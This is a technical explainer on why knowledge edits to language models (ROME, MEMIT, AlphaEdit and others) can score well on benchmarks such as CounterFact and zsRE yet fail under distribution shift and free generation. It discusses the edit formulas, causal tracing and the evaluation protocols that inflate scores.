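# Why knowledge edits to language models can fail outside the tests they pass

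## What a knowledge edit is and what its tests measure

A knowledge edit is a change to a trained language model that makes it give a new answer about one fact, without full retraining. The edit usually changes only a few weight matrices. A method that produces such edits is called an editor. Editors now often score above 90% on the prompts researchers use to test them, but it is still unclear how well these scores predict the edited model's behavior in ordinary use.

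Researchers in this field represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being located in a city, and the object is Seattle. The prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" contains the subject and relation, and the model completes it with the object. Editing the fact means changing the object, so that the model completes the same prompt with "Paris". This format suits the kind of fact found in an encyclopedia infobox, but it leaves out much else that a model can get right or wrong. Meng and colleagues note that they did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

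A model's knowledge stops where its training data stops, and some of what it learned was wrong. Retraining fixes both problems but takes a great deal of time and money, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new text, is cheaper but gives little control over what else changes. Retrieval, which means fetching relevant passages and giving them to the model along with the question, is also cheaper, but it often brings in noise and works on whole passages rather than single facts. A table in the survey compares six techniques on whether they change few parameters and whether they give precise control, and only knowledge editing gets a tick for both. The table is better read as a statement of what editing is for than as a measurement, because whether editing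 gives precise control is in dispute.

### The families of editors

Locate-then-edit methods dominate recent work. They choose the layers and token position where the model seems to retrieve a fact, then change weights in those layers. ROME, from Meng and colleagues, changes one matrix to insert one fact. MEMIT extends this to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to protect the model's existing knowledge.

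Learned editors such as MEND train an auxiliary network to turn the training signal for a new fact into a weight update. External memories leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts separately. GRACE stores them in a table of keys and values that the model reads from as it runs, and WISE stores them in an extra set of parameters. Constrained fine-tuning is ordinary training on the new fact with a limit on how much any single weight can change.

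Researchers disagree about which methods count as model editing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, class GRACE with retrieval and exclude it. Zhang and colleagues include even a prompt that states the new fact, provided it gets the model to answer accordingly. Any claim that "editing" does or does not hold up should therefore specify the methods it covers, because there is little reason to expect a lookup table and a rewritten matrix to fail in the same way.

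### One item, four tests

One item in CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits, has the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The old answer is French, and the edit target is English. Darrieux was a French actress, so the edit replaces a truth with a falsehood. This is deliberate, because a model might already assign a high probability to a true update, and earlier benchmarks had made editing look easy by testing answers that were likely before the edit. A false answer normally starts with a low probability, so if the model gives it afterward, the edit is probably the cause.

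Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for editing. For Darrieux, the tester runs the same sentence again and checks whether the model answers "English." This is the one thing the editor optimized for, so efficacy is close to a sanity check.

Generalization is the share of edits for which the model also gives the new answer to paraphrases of the edited prompt, such as "Danielle Darrieux's native language is". This test is meant to catch an edit that has attached "English" to one string of words without changing the model's information about Darrieux.

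Specificity, or locality, is the share of test prompts about other facts whose answers the edit leaves unchanged. In CounterFact, these prompts are about neighboring subjects, for whom the old answer is true under the same relation. If an edit changes a native French speaker's mother tongue to English, the prompts ask for the mother tongue of other native French speakers, such as Montesquieu. If the model now answers English for Montesquieu too, the edit has affected a fact it was not meant to change.

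Portability is the share of questions depending on the edited fact that the model answers consistently with it. After the edit to Darrieux's mother tongue, for example, a model that has absorbed the new fact should say that her mother tongue is a Germanic language rather than a Romance one, though no one edited that answer directly. CounterFact's main scores include no such measure. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues argue that checking only the injected fact and whether other subjects have changed is too limited a test. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it names as the iconic landmark in Seattle, which requires a second edit.

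### The two standard datasets

Most editing papers report results on zsRE, CounterFact or both. zsRE is named after zero-shot relation extraction, the task it was collected for, and its records are questions with answers. In one record, the question is where Watts Humphrey studied and the answer is the Illinois Institute of Technology. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 of these records, each with one fact to install, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact for measuring specificity.

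Unlike zsRE, CounterFact was designed to test edits. It has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects. Each record has about two paraphrase prompts, ten neighborhood prompts and three prompts for free text. Its creators started from ParaRel, an existing collection of facts with paraphrased prompts, and added material from Wikidata, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which reuses the dataset on a different kind of model.

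Whether a test detects damage from an edit can depend on the dataset. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on zsRE facts, specificity fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. When they did the same with CounterFact, it fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two datasets use different scoring rules, so the drops are not strictly comparable, but Meng and colleagues convincingly explain most of the contrast. The unrelated facts in zsRE come from a huge pool, and an edit about one person is unlikely to disturb a random fact about something else. Edits are more likely to disturb closely related facts, which CounterFact tests. Meng and colleagues conclude that specificity on zsRE is "not a sensitive measure" of damage, so a small drop there is weak evidence that an edit did little harm.

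Here is how the main editors of the time compared on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, in the figures of Meng and colleagues (percent):

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

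The four editors have similar efficacy scores but differ on the other two measures. Fine-tuning generalizes well but damages neighboring facts, while constrained fine-tuning does roughly the reverse. ROME does well on both, which explains much of why locate-then-edit methods became dominant. In this first study, fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, over 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they also found it somewhat less fluent, although the automatic fluency measure had shown almost no difference.

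### What counts as a correct answer

The unedited model in the first row of the table scores 22.2% on efficacy, which is odd because the answers being tested are false and nobody has installed them yet.

CounterFact's usual scoring rule counts an edit as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and ignores every other possible continuation. Suppose that after the edit the model gives the new answer, "English", a probability of 4%, the old answer, "French", 3%, and some third word 30%. The edit passes, but a user would most likely see the third word. Even before any edit, GPT-2 XL ranked the false answer above the true one on about a fifth of the records, which mostly reflects its weak grasp of those facts. The specificity test is similarly loose. A neighbor counts as intact if its true answer is still more probable than the newly installed one, so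 the probability of "French" for Montesquieu could fall from 60% to 5% and still pass, provided "English" stays below 5%.

Exact match is stricter because it requires the model to produce the same tokens as the new answer. The rule Meng and colleagues applied to zsRE is closer to this, since it requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. They had little alternative, because zsRE records don't include an old answer to compare against.

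Liu and colleagues scored the same edits under both the loose rule and exact match, after applying 2,000 edits to each model in batches of 100. The rule made little difference for MEMIT on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where efficacy was 99.6% under the loose rule and 98.2% under exact match. The difference was larger for AlphaEdit on Wiki-Counterfact, a dataset from the survey by Zhang and colleagues. There, efficacy fell from 92.4% under the loose rule to 65.4% under exact match with the same model, and from 86.7% to 42.0% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Answer length may account for some of this gap, since exact match needs every token to be right, but Liu and colleagues do not break the gap down. An efficacy score such as 92% is hard to interpret without knowing the rule, dataset and model used.

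Weight editing requires access to a model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download. The models studied are small by current standards. GPT-2 XL is among the oldest, and most later studies use models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Distribution shift and its two penalties

All these scores come from an evaluation distribution, which is a particular set of prompts, answer formats and scoring rules. Distribution shift is any systematic difference between this distribution and the conditions in which people use the edited model. Users word their questions differently from the test prompts, put other text before the questions and want whole paragraphs in reply. Someone may also train the model further after the edit.

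Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, developed a way to measure how much worse an edited model performs under a shift. They distinguish two penalties. Here $A(f, D)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on data $D$, and $f'$ is the model after the edit.

The first penalty concerns the original task, the one the model could do before anyone edited it. Take test data for that task, shift the data in some way, and compare the two models on the result:

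$$A(f', D_{\text{original, shifted}}) - A(f, D_{\text{original, shifted}})$$

A negative value means that the edit has made the model more fragile at its old job. The second penalty concerns the behavior that the edit was supposed to install. Here the comparison is between shifted and unshifted data for the edited task, with the edited model on both sides:

$$A(f', D_{\text{edit, shifted}}) - A(f', D_{\text{edit}})$$

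A negative value here means that the new behavior works under the conditions of the edit and works less well outside them.

Brown and colleagues tested this on 136 editing datasets and 95 corrupted variants of each, for a total of nearly 13,000 shifted datasets. Every kind of edit they tried had negative penalties. Low-rank rewriting, which restricts the change in a weight matrix to a few directions, reduced performance on the original task less than the other editors did. The paper plots the penalties but does not tabulate them, so their direction is easier to cite than their size.

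The study edited two image classifiers, VGG16 and a vision transformer, and CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that matches images with text. It explicitly excludes language models. Its shifts were degraded images. A photograph of a cat can be blurred by degrees and still show a cat, but there is no comparable scale for changing one question about Danielle Darrieux into another. The study's numbers therefore do not transfer to language models, although its definitions do. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma et al., 2024) reports a drop of the second kind in language models, with performance declining significantly on rephrased prompts like those real users write.

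Comparing the two penalties with CounterFact also shows a gap in the standard tests. Paraphrase prompts roughly approximate the second penalty, but none of the usual scores measures the first, because the neighborhood prompts ask about other facts only in plain wording. After an edit, the model might still answer "French" to a simple question about Montesquieu's language but be more easily led to a different answer when the question is less simple, and the specificity score would not change.

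### From a score to trust

Suppose a model has come through all of this with high marks, and someone wants to put it to work on that basis. The inference from the marks to the decision needs more than the marks. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The scored output is what a user would get. This is already doubtful under the loose rule, and even exact match can flatter a model if the tester feeds it the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it goes (a practice known as teacher forcing).
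2. Success on the tested wordings carries over to other wordings. Two paraphrases per fact have to stand in for every way of asking, and for whatever text comes before the question.
3. A model that gives the new answer treats it as a fact. It would choose English over French if offered both, and it would reason from English when a further question depends on it.
4. Whatever the specificity prompts do not show as changed is unchanged. Ten neighbors have to speak for the rest of what the model can do.
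5. The edit survives later changes to the model, such as more edits, further fine-tuning, or compression to fit cheaper hardware.

Therefore a high score warrants trust in the edited model.

The five premises can fail separately. An edit could hold in every wording and still leave the model classifying Darrieux's mother tongue as a Romance language. Another could pass every test when it is made and be lost in the next round of fine-tuning. A premise may also hold for one editor on one model and fail for a different editor or model, so evidence against any premise must specify the editor, the model and the scoring rule.

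## How a rank-one edit changes what the model computes

Two of the five premises are that an edit carries over to other wordings and that it leaves other facts unchanged. The standard tests score these separately, but in a locate-then-edit method the same multiplication carries the new answer to both paraphrases and other subjects. For ROME, a short formula gives the share of the edit that each one receives.

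### The MLP layer as a memory

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token, called its hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden states using attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W$. The model then adds this output to the hidden state.

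ROME treats $W$ as a memory that takes in a vector $k$, called a key, and returns a vector $v = Wk$, called a value. Any matrix can store such pairs. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the corresponding values are the columns of $V$, then $W$ is chosen so that $WK$ is as close as possible to $V$. In the Darrieux example, the key is the vector entering $W$ at the last token of her name. The value is the vector $W$ returns there, which on this view includes the information that her mother tongue is French.

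The same explanation applies to matrices outside MLPs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* uses the same method on three kinds of matrix in Mamba, which is not a transformer. The choice of which matrix to edit therefore needs a separate justification, which for ROME came from causal tracing.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing damages a model's processing of a prompt and then looks for the hidden states that repair it. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

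1. They ran the prompt normally and recorded every hidden state.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), so that the model mostly lost track of which subject the prompt was about.
3. They repeated the noisy run but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored state carried information that the noise had destroyed.

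Over 1,000 facts that the model completes correctly, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs by 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

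The location is only approximate. The MLP figure comes from restoring ten neighboring layers at once, because restoring one layer's MLP output alone had almost no effect. But ROME edits a single layer, the 18th in GPT-2 XL. It also writes at the last token of the subject's name, which isn't always the decisive one. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, its answer depended on the word "Windows" rather than the last words of the name.

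### Choosing the key and the value

The key for Darrieux varies somewhat with the text before her name. ROME has the model generate short random texts $x_j$, appends the subject $s$ to each, and averages the resulting keys:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The paper's main text describes 50 such prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix describes 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Leaving the prefixes out lowered ROME's combined CounterFact score (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity) from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding ten prefixes of 50 tokens raised it only to 89.3. This is weak evidence about whether longer prefixes would help an edit persist through a long conversation, because CounterFact's prompts are short.

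Each of these texts ends with the subject, so $k_*$ contains nothing specific to mother tongues, and the relation affects the edit only through the value. A question about Darrieux's birthplace will probably produce a similar key and receive much of the same edit.

ROME finds the value, a vector $v_*$, by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the vector in a direction that reduces an error. The aim is to make the model predict "English" when $v_*$ replaces the MLP's output at the end of Darrieux's name. The search again uses random prefixes, and it changes no weights. A second term in the error penalizes changes in what the model predicts after "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that the model should still describe her as an actress.

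That second term may do little. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed it from ROME and measured single edits on zsRE. Edit success fell from 96.22% to 96.20%, and specificity from 98.39% to 98.28%. This result is hard to interpret because zsRE's specificity score barely reflects damage. But the term doesn't always keep a subject's identity intact. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

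### The update and how far it reaches

ROME now has to change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$, while disturbing the rest of the memory as little as possible. Formally, it minimizes $\|W'K - V\|$ subject to $W'k_* = v_*$. The solution is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad C = KK^T$$

The residual, $v_* - Wk_*$, is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix currently returns. The row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ determines how strongly each key triggers the change. Multiplying the residual, a column vector, by this row gives a rank-one matrix, hence the name ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

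The matrix $C$ measures how much ordinary keys use each direction. Nobody has the keys a model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys produced by running Wikipedia articles through the model. The sample draws on every token in the text, including function words and punctuation, so it represents running prose better than facts about people like Darrieux.

The published derivation assumes that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit to its keys and values. That is a strong assumption about a network trained to predict text, but the formula doesn't depend on it. Choosing the edit that minimizes the total squared change in the outputs for the sampled keys gives the same update, whatever those outputs are.

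The formula's effect on other inputs follows in one step. Multiply the new matrix by any other key $k$:

$$W'k = Wk + g(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edit adds the same residual to the output for every key, scaled by a number $g(k)$ that depends on the key. For the edited key, $g$ is exactly 1. If $g$ is 0, the output doesn't change, and if $g$ is negative, it changes in the opposite direction. If a paraphrase has a low $g$, the model may still give the old answer, and the edit fails to generalize. If another subject has a high $g$, the model may give the new answer for that subject too. Gu and colleagues give a more general version that covers several edits at once. For an update $\Delta W = UV^T$, the output for an input $z$ changes by $U(V^T z)$, so how well the original output is preserved depends on how much $z$ overlaps with the directions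 in $V$.

For most text the overlap is small. Suppose $k_*$ is of average distinctiveness, meaning that $k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$ equals the average of $k^T C^{-1} k$ over keys $k$ in the sampled text, with $C$ scaled as a mean. The root-mean-square of $g$ over that text is then $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Gu and colleagues put $d$ above 10,000 in the models they study, so a typical unrelated key would receive about 1% of the edit. This helps explain why tests on randomly chosen facts show few side effects. The risk is greater for keys that resemble $k_*$, which can belong to a paraphrase or to a neighboring subject.

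### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and do not come from a real model. Let each key have two entries, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = (2, 1)$$

Ordinary text uses the first direction heavily and the second less. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ gives $(0.5, 1)$, and the denominator of $g$ is $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. A key $(a, b)$ therefore receives $g = (0.5a + b)/2$. The last column shows what each key would receive if the editor ignored $C$ and used only the key's overlap with $k_*$.

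| Input | Key | $g$ | $g$ without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | (2, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Same question after a long context | (2, 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Different subject | (2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Using $C$ helps because it discounts the direction common to all keys, which cuts the other subject's share from 0.80 to 0.50. But the long context has nearly removed the distinctive part of the edited subject's key, so the edited question and the other subject now give the matrix almost the same input.

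Suppose the model switches to the new answer once an input receives 0.7 of the residual. It then gives the new answer for the edited prompt and the paraphrase, and correctly keeps the original answer for the different subject. But it also gives the old answer when the question follows a long context, where it should give the new one.

Making the edit stronger does not cleanly separate the long-context question from the different subject, because it multiplies both inputs' shares of the residual equally. The different subject always receives 91% of what the long-context question receives. If both inputs have the same threshold, the long-context question switches when the edit is multiplied by 1.27, and the different subject switches at 1.40. But if the different subject needs 10% less of the residual to switch, it switches at 1.26, before the long-context question does. Even between 1.27 and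 1.40, the edited prompt gets at least 27% more of the residual than the search for $v_*$ allowed for.

The formula gives the share of the edit that leaves one matrix at one token. In a real model, attention still has to carry it to the end of the prompt, and later layers rescale it, add to it and pass it through further nonlinear functions. A share of 0.55 might therefore be enough to change the answer to one question and not another. Context can also affect the answer by routes that bypass the edited matrix, for instance if an earlier paragraph mentions French. The example also exaggerates the overlap between keys because it has only two dimensions. Tests on real models confirm that edits do fail on reworded or longer prompts, and the example shows why this can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

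*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) tests the region around an edited prompt more directly. It adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings and compares the final hidden states before and after the edit. With AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, the average similarity is about 68 on a scale where 100 means no change. The paper counts this change as damage, which seems too strict when the noise is small. A slightly perturbed question about Darrieux's mother tongue is arguably still the same question, so its answer should change with the edit.

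### MEMIT: many edits over several layers

Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts together. It stacks the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the residuals in $R$, and computes

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over sampled text, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ protects the old associations more, at the expense of the new ones. The right setting depends on the model. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 15,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) but 4,000 for LLaMA.

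Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force the matrix to return the new value exactly. For a single edit in a single layer, each key receives ROME's $g(k)$, computed with $C_0$, times $q/(1+q)$, where $q = k_*^T C_0^{-1} k_*$. This factor is below 1 and is the same for every key, so MEMIT's softer constraint doesn't change the ratio between what a paraphrase and a bystander receive. With many edits, a bystander's key receives a weighted sum of all the residuals, so even tiny contributions can add up when there are 10,000 of them.

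The other difference is that MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had singled out. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each new fact, gradient descent finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer.
2. Starting at layer 3, MEMIT updates the MLP matrix to close one-sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and the target.
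3. It runs the prompts again, because the change in layer 3 has altered the keys in every later layer.
4. Layer 4 closes one-fifth of the remaining gap, layer 5 one-quarter, and so on until layer 8 takes whatever is left.

MEMIT spreads the change to keep each matrix close to its original state, which earlier work had linked to robustness. This helped at scale. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had 96.7% efficacy and 89.7% generalization, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, had 21.0% efficacy and 0.9% specificity, compared with 27.0% specificity for the unedited model. The repeated rank-one changes had evidently severely damaged the model. MEMIT's specificity was 26.6%, although zsRE's measure of specificity is, again, insensitive.

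### AlphaEdit: keeping out of used directions

MEMIT balances preserving existing outputs against storing new facts, so the existing outputs can still change if the new facts carry enough weight. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to remove this trade-off in *AlphaEdit*. If ordinary keys never use some directions, an update that responds only to those directions cannot change the outputs for ordinary keys.

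AlphaEdit starts with a matrix $K_0$ of preserved keys, typically 100,000 drawn from Wikipedia. It computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$, which are the independent directions of the key space, and their eigenvalues, which measure how much the preserved keys use each direction. It then builds a projection matrix $P$ from the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to zero. Multiplying a key by $P$ removes the part of the key that lies in the other directions. Any update of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, so $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$.

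The final formula looks much like MEMIT's. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, the two updates are

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^T\,(K_pK_p^T + K_1K_1^T + K_0K_0^T)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

Fang and colleagues describe the projection as one extra line of code, but it has a large effect on test scores. After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy and 94.2% on generalization, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT.

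The guarantee is only approximate. ROME's formula needs $C$ to be invertible, which means that the sampled keys span every direction. Any nonzero update therefore changes the output for at least one of them. AlphaEdit gets around this by treating eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero, which lets the preserved outputs change slightly. Their squared changes, summed over the sample, can reach 0.01 times the squared size of the update.

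The cut-off also determines how many directions are protected. Gu and colleagues count fewer than 20 protected dimensions out of more than 10,000. Protecting these has some value because they are the directions ordinary text uses most. But if the count is right, an update can still respond to nearly everything that distinguishes one subject's key from another's.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the guarantee depends on the editor having picked the right token and covers only the fixed sample from which $P$ was computed. They reproduced the original scores and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but degraded after about 5,000. Answers about neighbors can also change even when the output for sampled Wikipedia text does not. In Fang and colleagues' own test, specificity on Llama-3-8B still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

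Projection can stop an edit from leaking to a different subject, but it can also weaken the edit where it should apply. In the constructed example, suppose that preserved keys never use the second direction, so that $P$ keeps only that direction. If we ignore the regularization term $I$, the different subject's share falls from 0.5 to 0. But the paraphrase's share also falls, from 0.8 to 0.6, and the share for the question after a long context falls from 0.55 to 0.1. The update now depends entirely on the distinctive part of the key, which the long context had greatly weakened. AlphaEdit's high generalization score suggests that CounterFact's short paraphrases keep enough of that part, but it doesn't show what happens in longer text.

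### Does tracing find the right place to edit?

All of this assumes that the edited matrix is a sensible place to make the change. Meng and colleagues supported that choice by testing ROME at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, roughly where tracing effects were strongest. Because this comparison averaged over many facts, it left open whether an editor can use tracing on an individual fact to decide where to change it.

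Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact and recorded how much of the lost probability each layer could restore, putting back five adjacent MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to edit the same fact at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 2% to 51% scores 0.5, because it gains 49 of the 98 percentage points available.

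Edits did not work better at layers with strong tracing effects, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, while tracing effects alone explained 1.6%. Adding tracing effects to the choice of layer raised the figure only to 94.8%.

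ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the poor results at the last layer. The near-zero correlation is therefore weaker evidence about where models store knowledge. Tracing is still of little use for choosing which layer to edit, since edits succeed at almost any layer.

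Hase and colleagues also ran checks that go some way toward answering the objection. The result held when they scored paraphrases and neighboring facts instead, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL, to zsRE or to a different way of locating facts. They also considered whether inserting a falsehood was simply the wrong task to compare with tracing, and devised four others:

- restoring the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject
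- erasing a fact
- strengthening a fact the model already has
- forcing the model to give the true answer even though noise hides the subject

The experiments tested these tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of constrained fine-tuning. Across all tasks and editors, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more unexplained than in the original test. Adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the true answer despite noise, which has little practical use and closely copies the tracing procedure. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

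Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there on average. They conclude that tracing finds where information about a fact is present as the model runs, whereas editing requires knowing where a change would alter the answer. The tests cover short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

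The best defense of locate-then-edit methods is that an edit can work even if the fact isn't stored in the layer being edited. Each layer adds to the same running hidden state, so a large enough addition at one layer could override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They leave this as a hypothesis and note a problem with it. Reordering a transformer's layers does great damage, so where information enters ought to matter.

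If the hypothesis is right, a successful edit shows that the new signal is stronger than the old one, which may still be present. "French" could remain in layers the editor didn't change, and the model could output it again whenever a prompt makes the edit's contribution small enough.

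## Scores under test conditions and answers in free generation

Someone who asks an edited model for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue gets whatever the model writes before it stops. Researchers often make the test easier by feeding the model parts of the correct answer, cutting its output to the length of that answer and giving partial credit. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed this help in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, and average success for six editing methods on one model fell from 96.8% to 38.5%.

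### Teacher forcing and partial credit

A one-word answer like "English" is too short to show the problem. Yang and colleagues ask who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Suppose each word is one token and the edited model's first choice is "Beyoncé", who recorded the song. In ordinary use, the model adds "Beyoncé" to the text and chooses the next word to follow it, so it might write "Beyoncé is the writer". This is called autoregressive decoding, or free generation.

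With teacher forcing, the tester replaces each token the model picks with the correct one before asking for the next. The model still picks "Beyoncé" first, but it then sees "BC" instead and correctly continues with "Jean". Next it wrongly picks "is", the tester supplies "and", and the model gets "Toby" and "Gad" right. If $x$ is the question, $y^*$ the correct answer and $\hat y$ the model's output, the two procedures choose token $j$ as follows:

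$$\text{teacher forcing: } \hat y_j = \arg\max_v\, p(v \mid x, y^*_{<j}) \qquad \text{free generation: } \hat y_j = \arg\max_v\, p(v \mid x, \hat y_{<j})$$

Three of the five tokens match, so the answer gets a token match ratio of 60%, even though a user would have read the wrong person's name.

Teacher forcing comes from training, where it keeps one early mistake from spoiling the rest of an example. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that it is also convenient for testing, because the model can process the question and the answer in a single pass. Yang and colleagues found teacher forcing in ROME's code for scoring zsRE and in EasyEdit, a widely used model-editing library.

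Teacher forcing would inflate scores less if tests required every token to be right. When a model predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing, the text it is given matches what it would have generated itself. Its free generation would therefore begin with the same answer, as long as it always picks the most probable token. Tests inflate scores by giving partial credit to answers with some wrong tokens, and by stopping at a fixed length, which leaves out whatever the model would have generated next.

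Teacher forcing can substantially raise even an unedited model's score. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE questions before any edit. It scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% without it.

### QAEdit and the WILD protocol

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing collections. Natural Questions supplied 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, TriviaQA supplied 11,313 trivia questions, and SimpleQA supplied 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which locate-then-edit methods need, and wrote a paraphrase to test generalization. To test specificity, each record includes a random question from zsRE, so the test is as insensitive to damage as the one in zsRE itself.

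The researchers edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. These edits correct real mistakes, unlike CounterFact's, which insert false statements.

Their protocol, WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding), changes four things about the usual test:

- A short instruction, "Please answer the question", comes before the question.
- The model writes freely, with no correct tokens supplied.
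- The output ends when the model produces a stop token, such as a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker.
- A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the output with the correct answer and marks it correct or incorrect.

Here are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit, with a fresh copy of the model for every edit (percent):

| Editor | Usual test | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 |
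| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| Average | 96.8 | 38.5 |

FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that counts only the tokens of the new answer toward the training error. Yang and colleagues present 96.8% as the level that earlier work reported. These six editors also average 96.8% on the same model and questions under the usual test, so the comparison is fairer than it first sounds.

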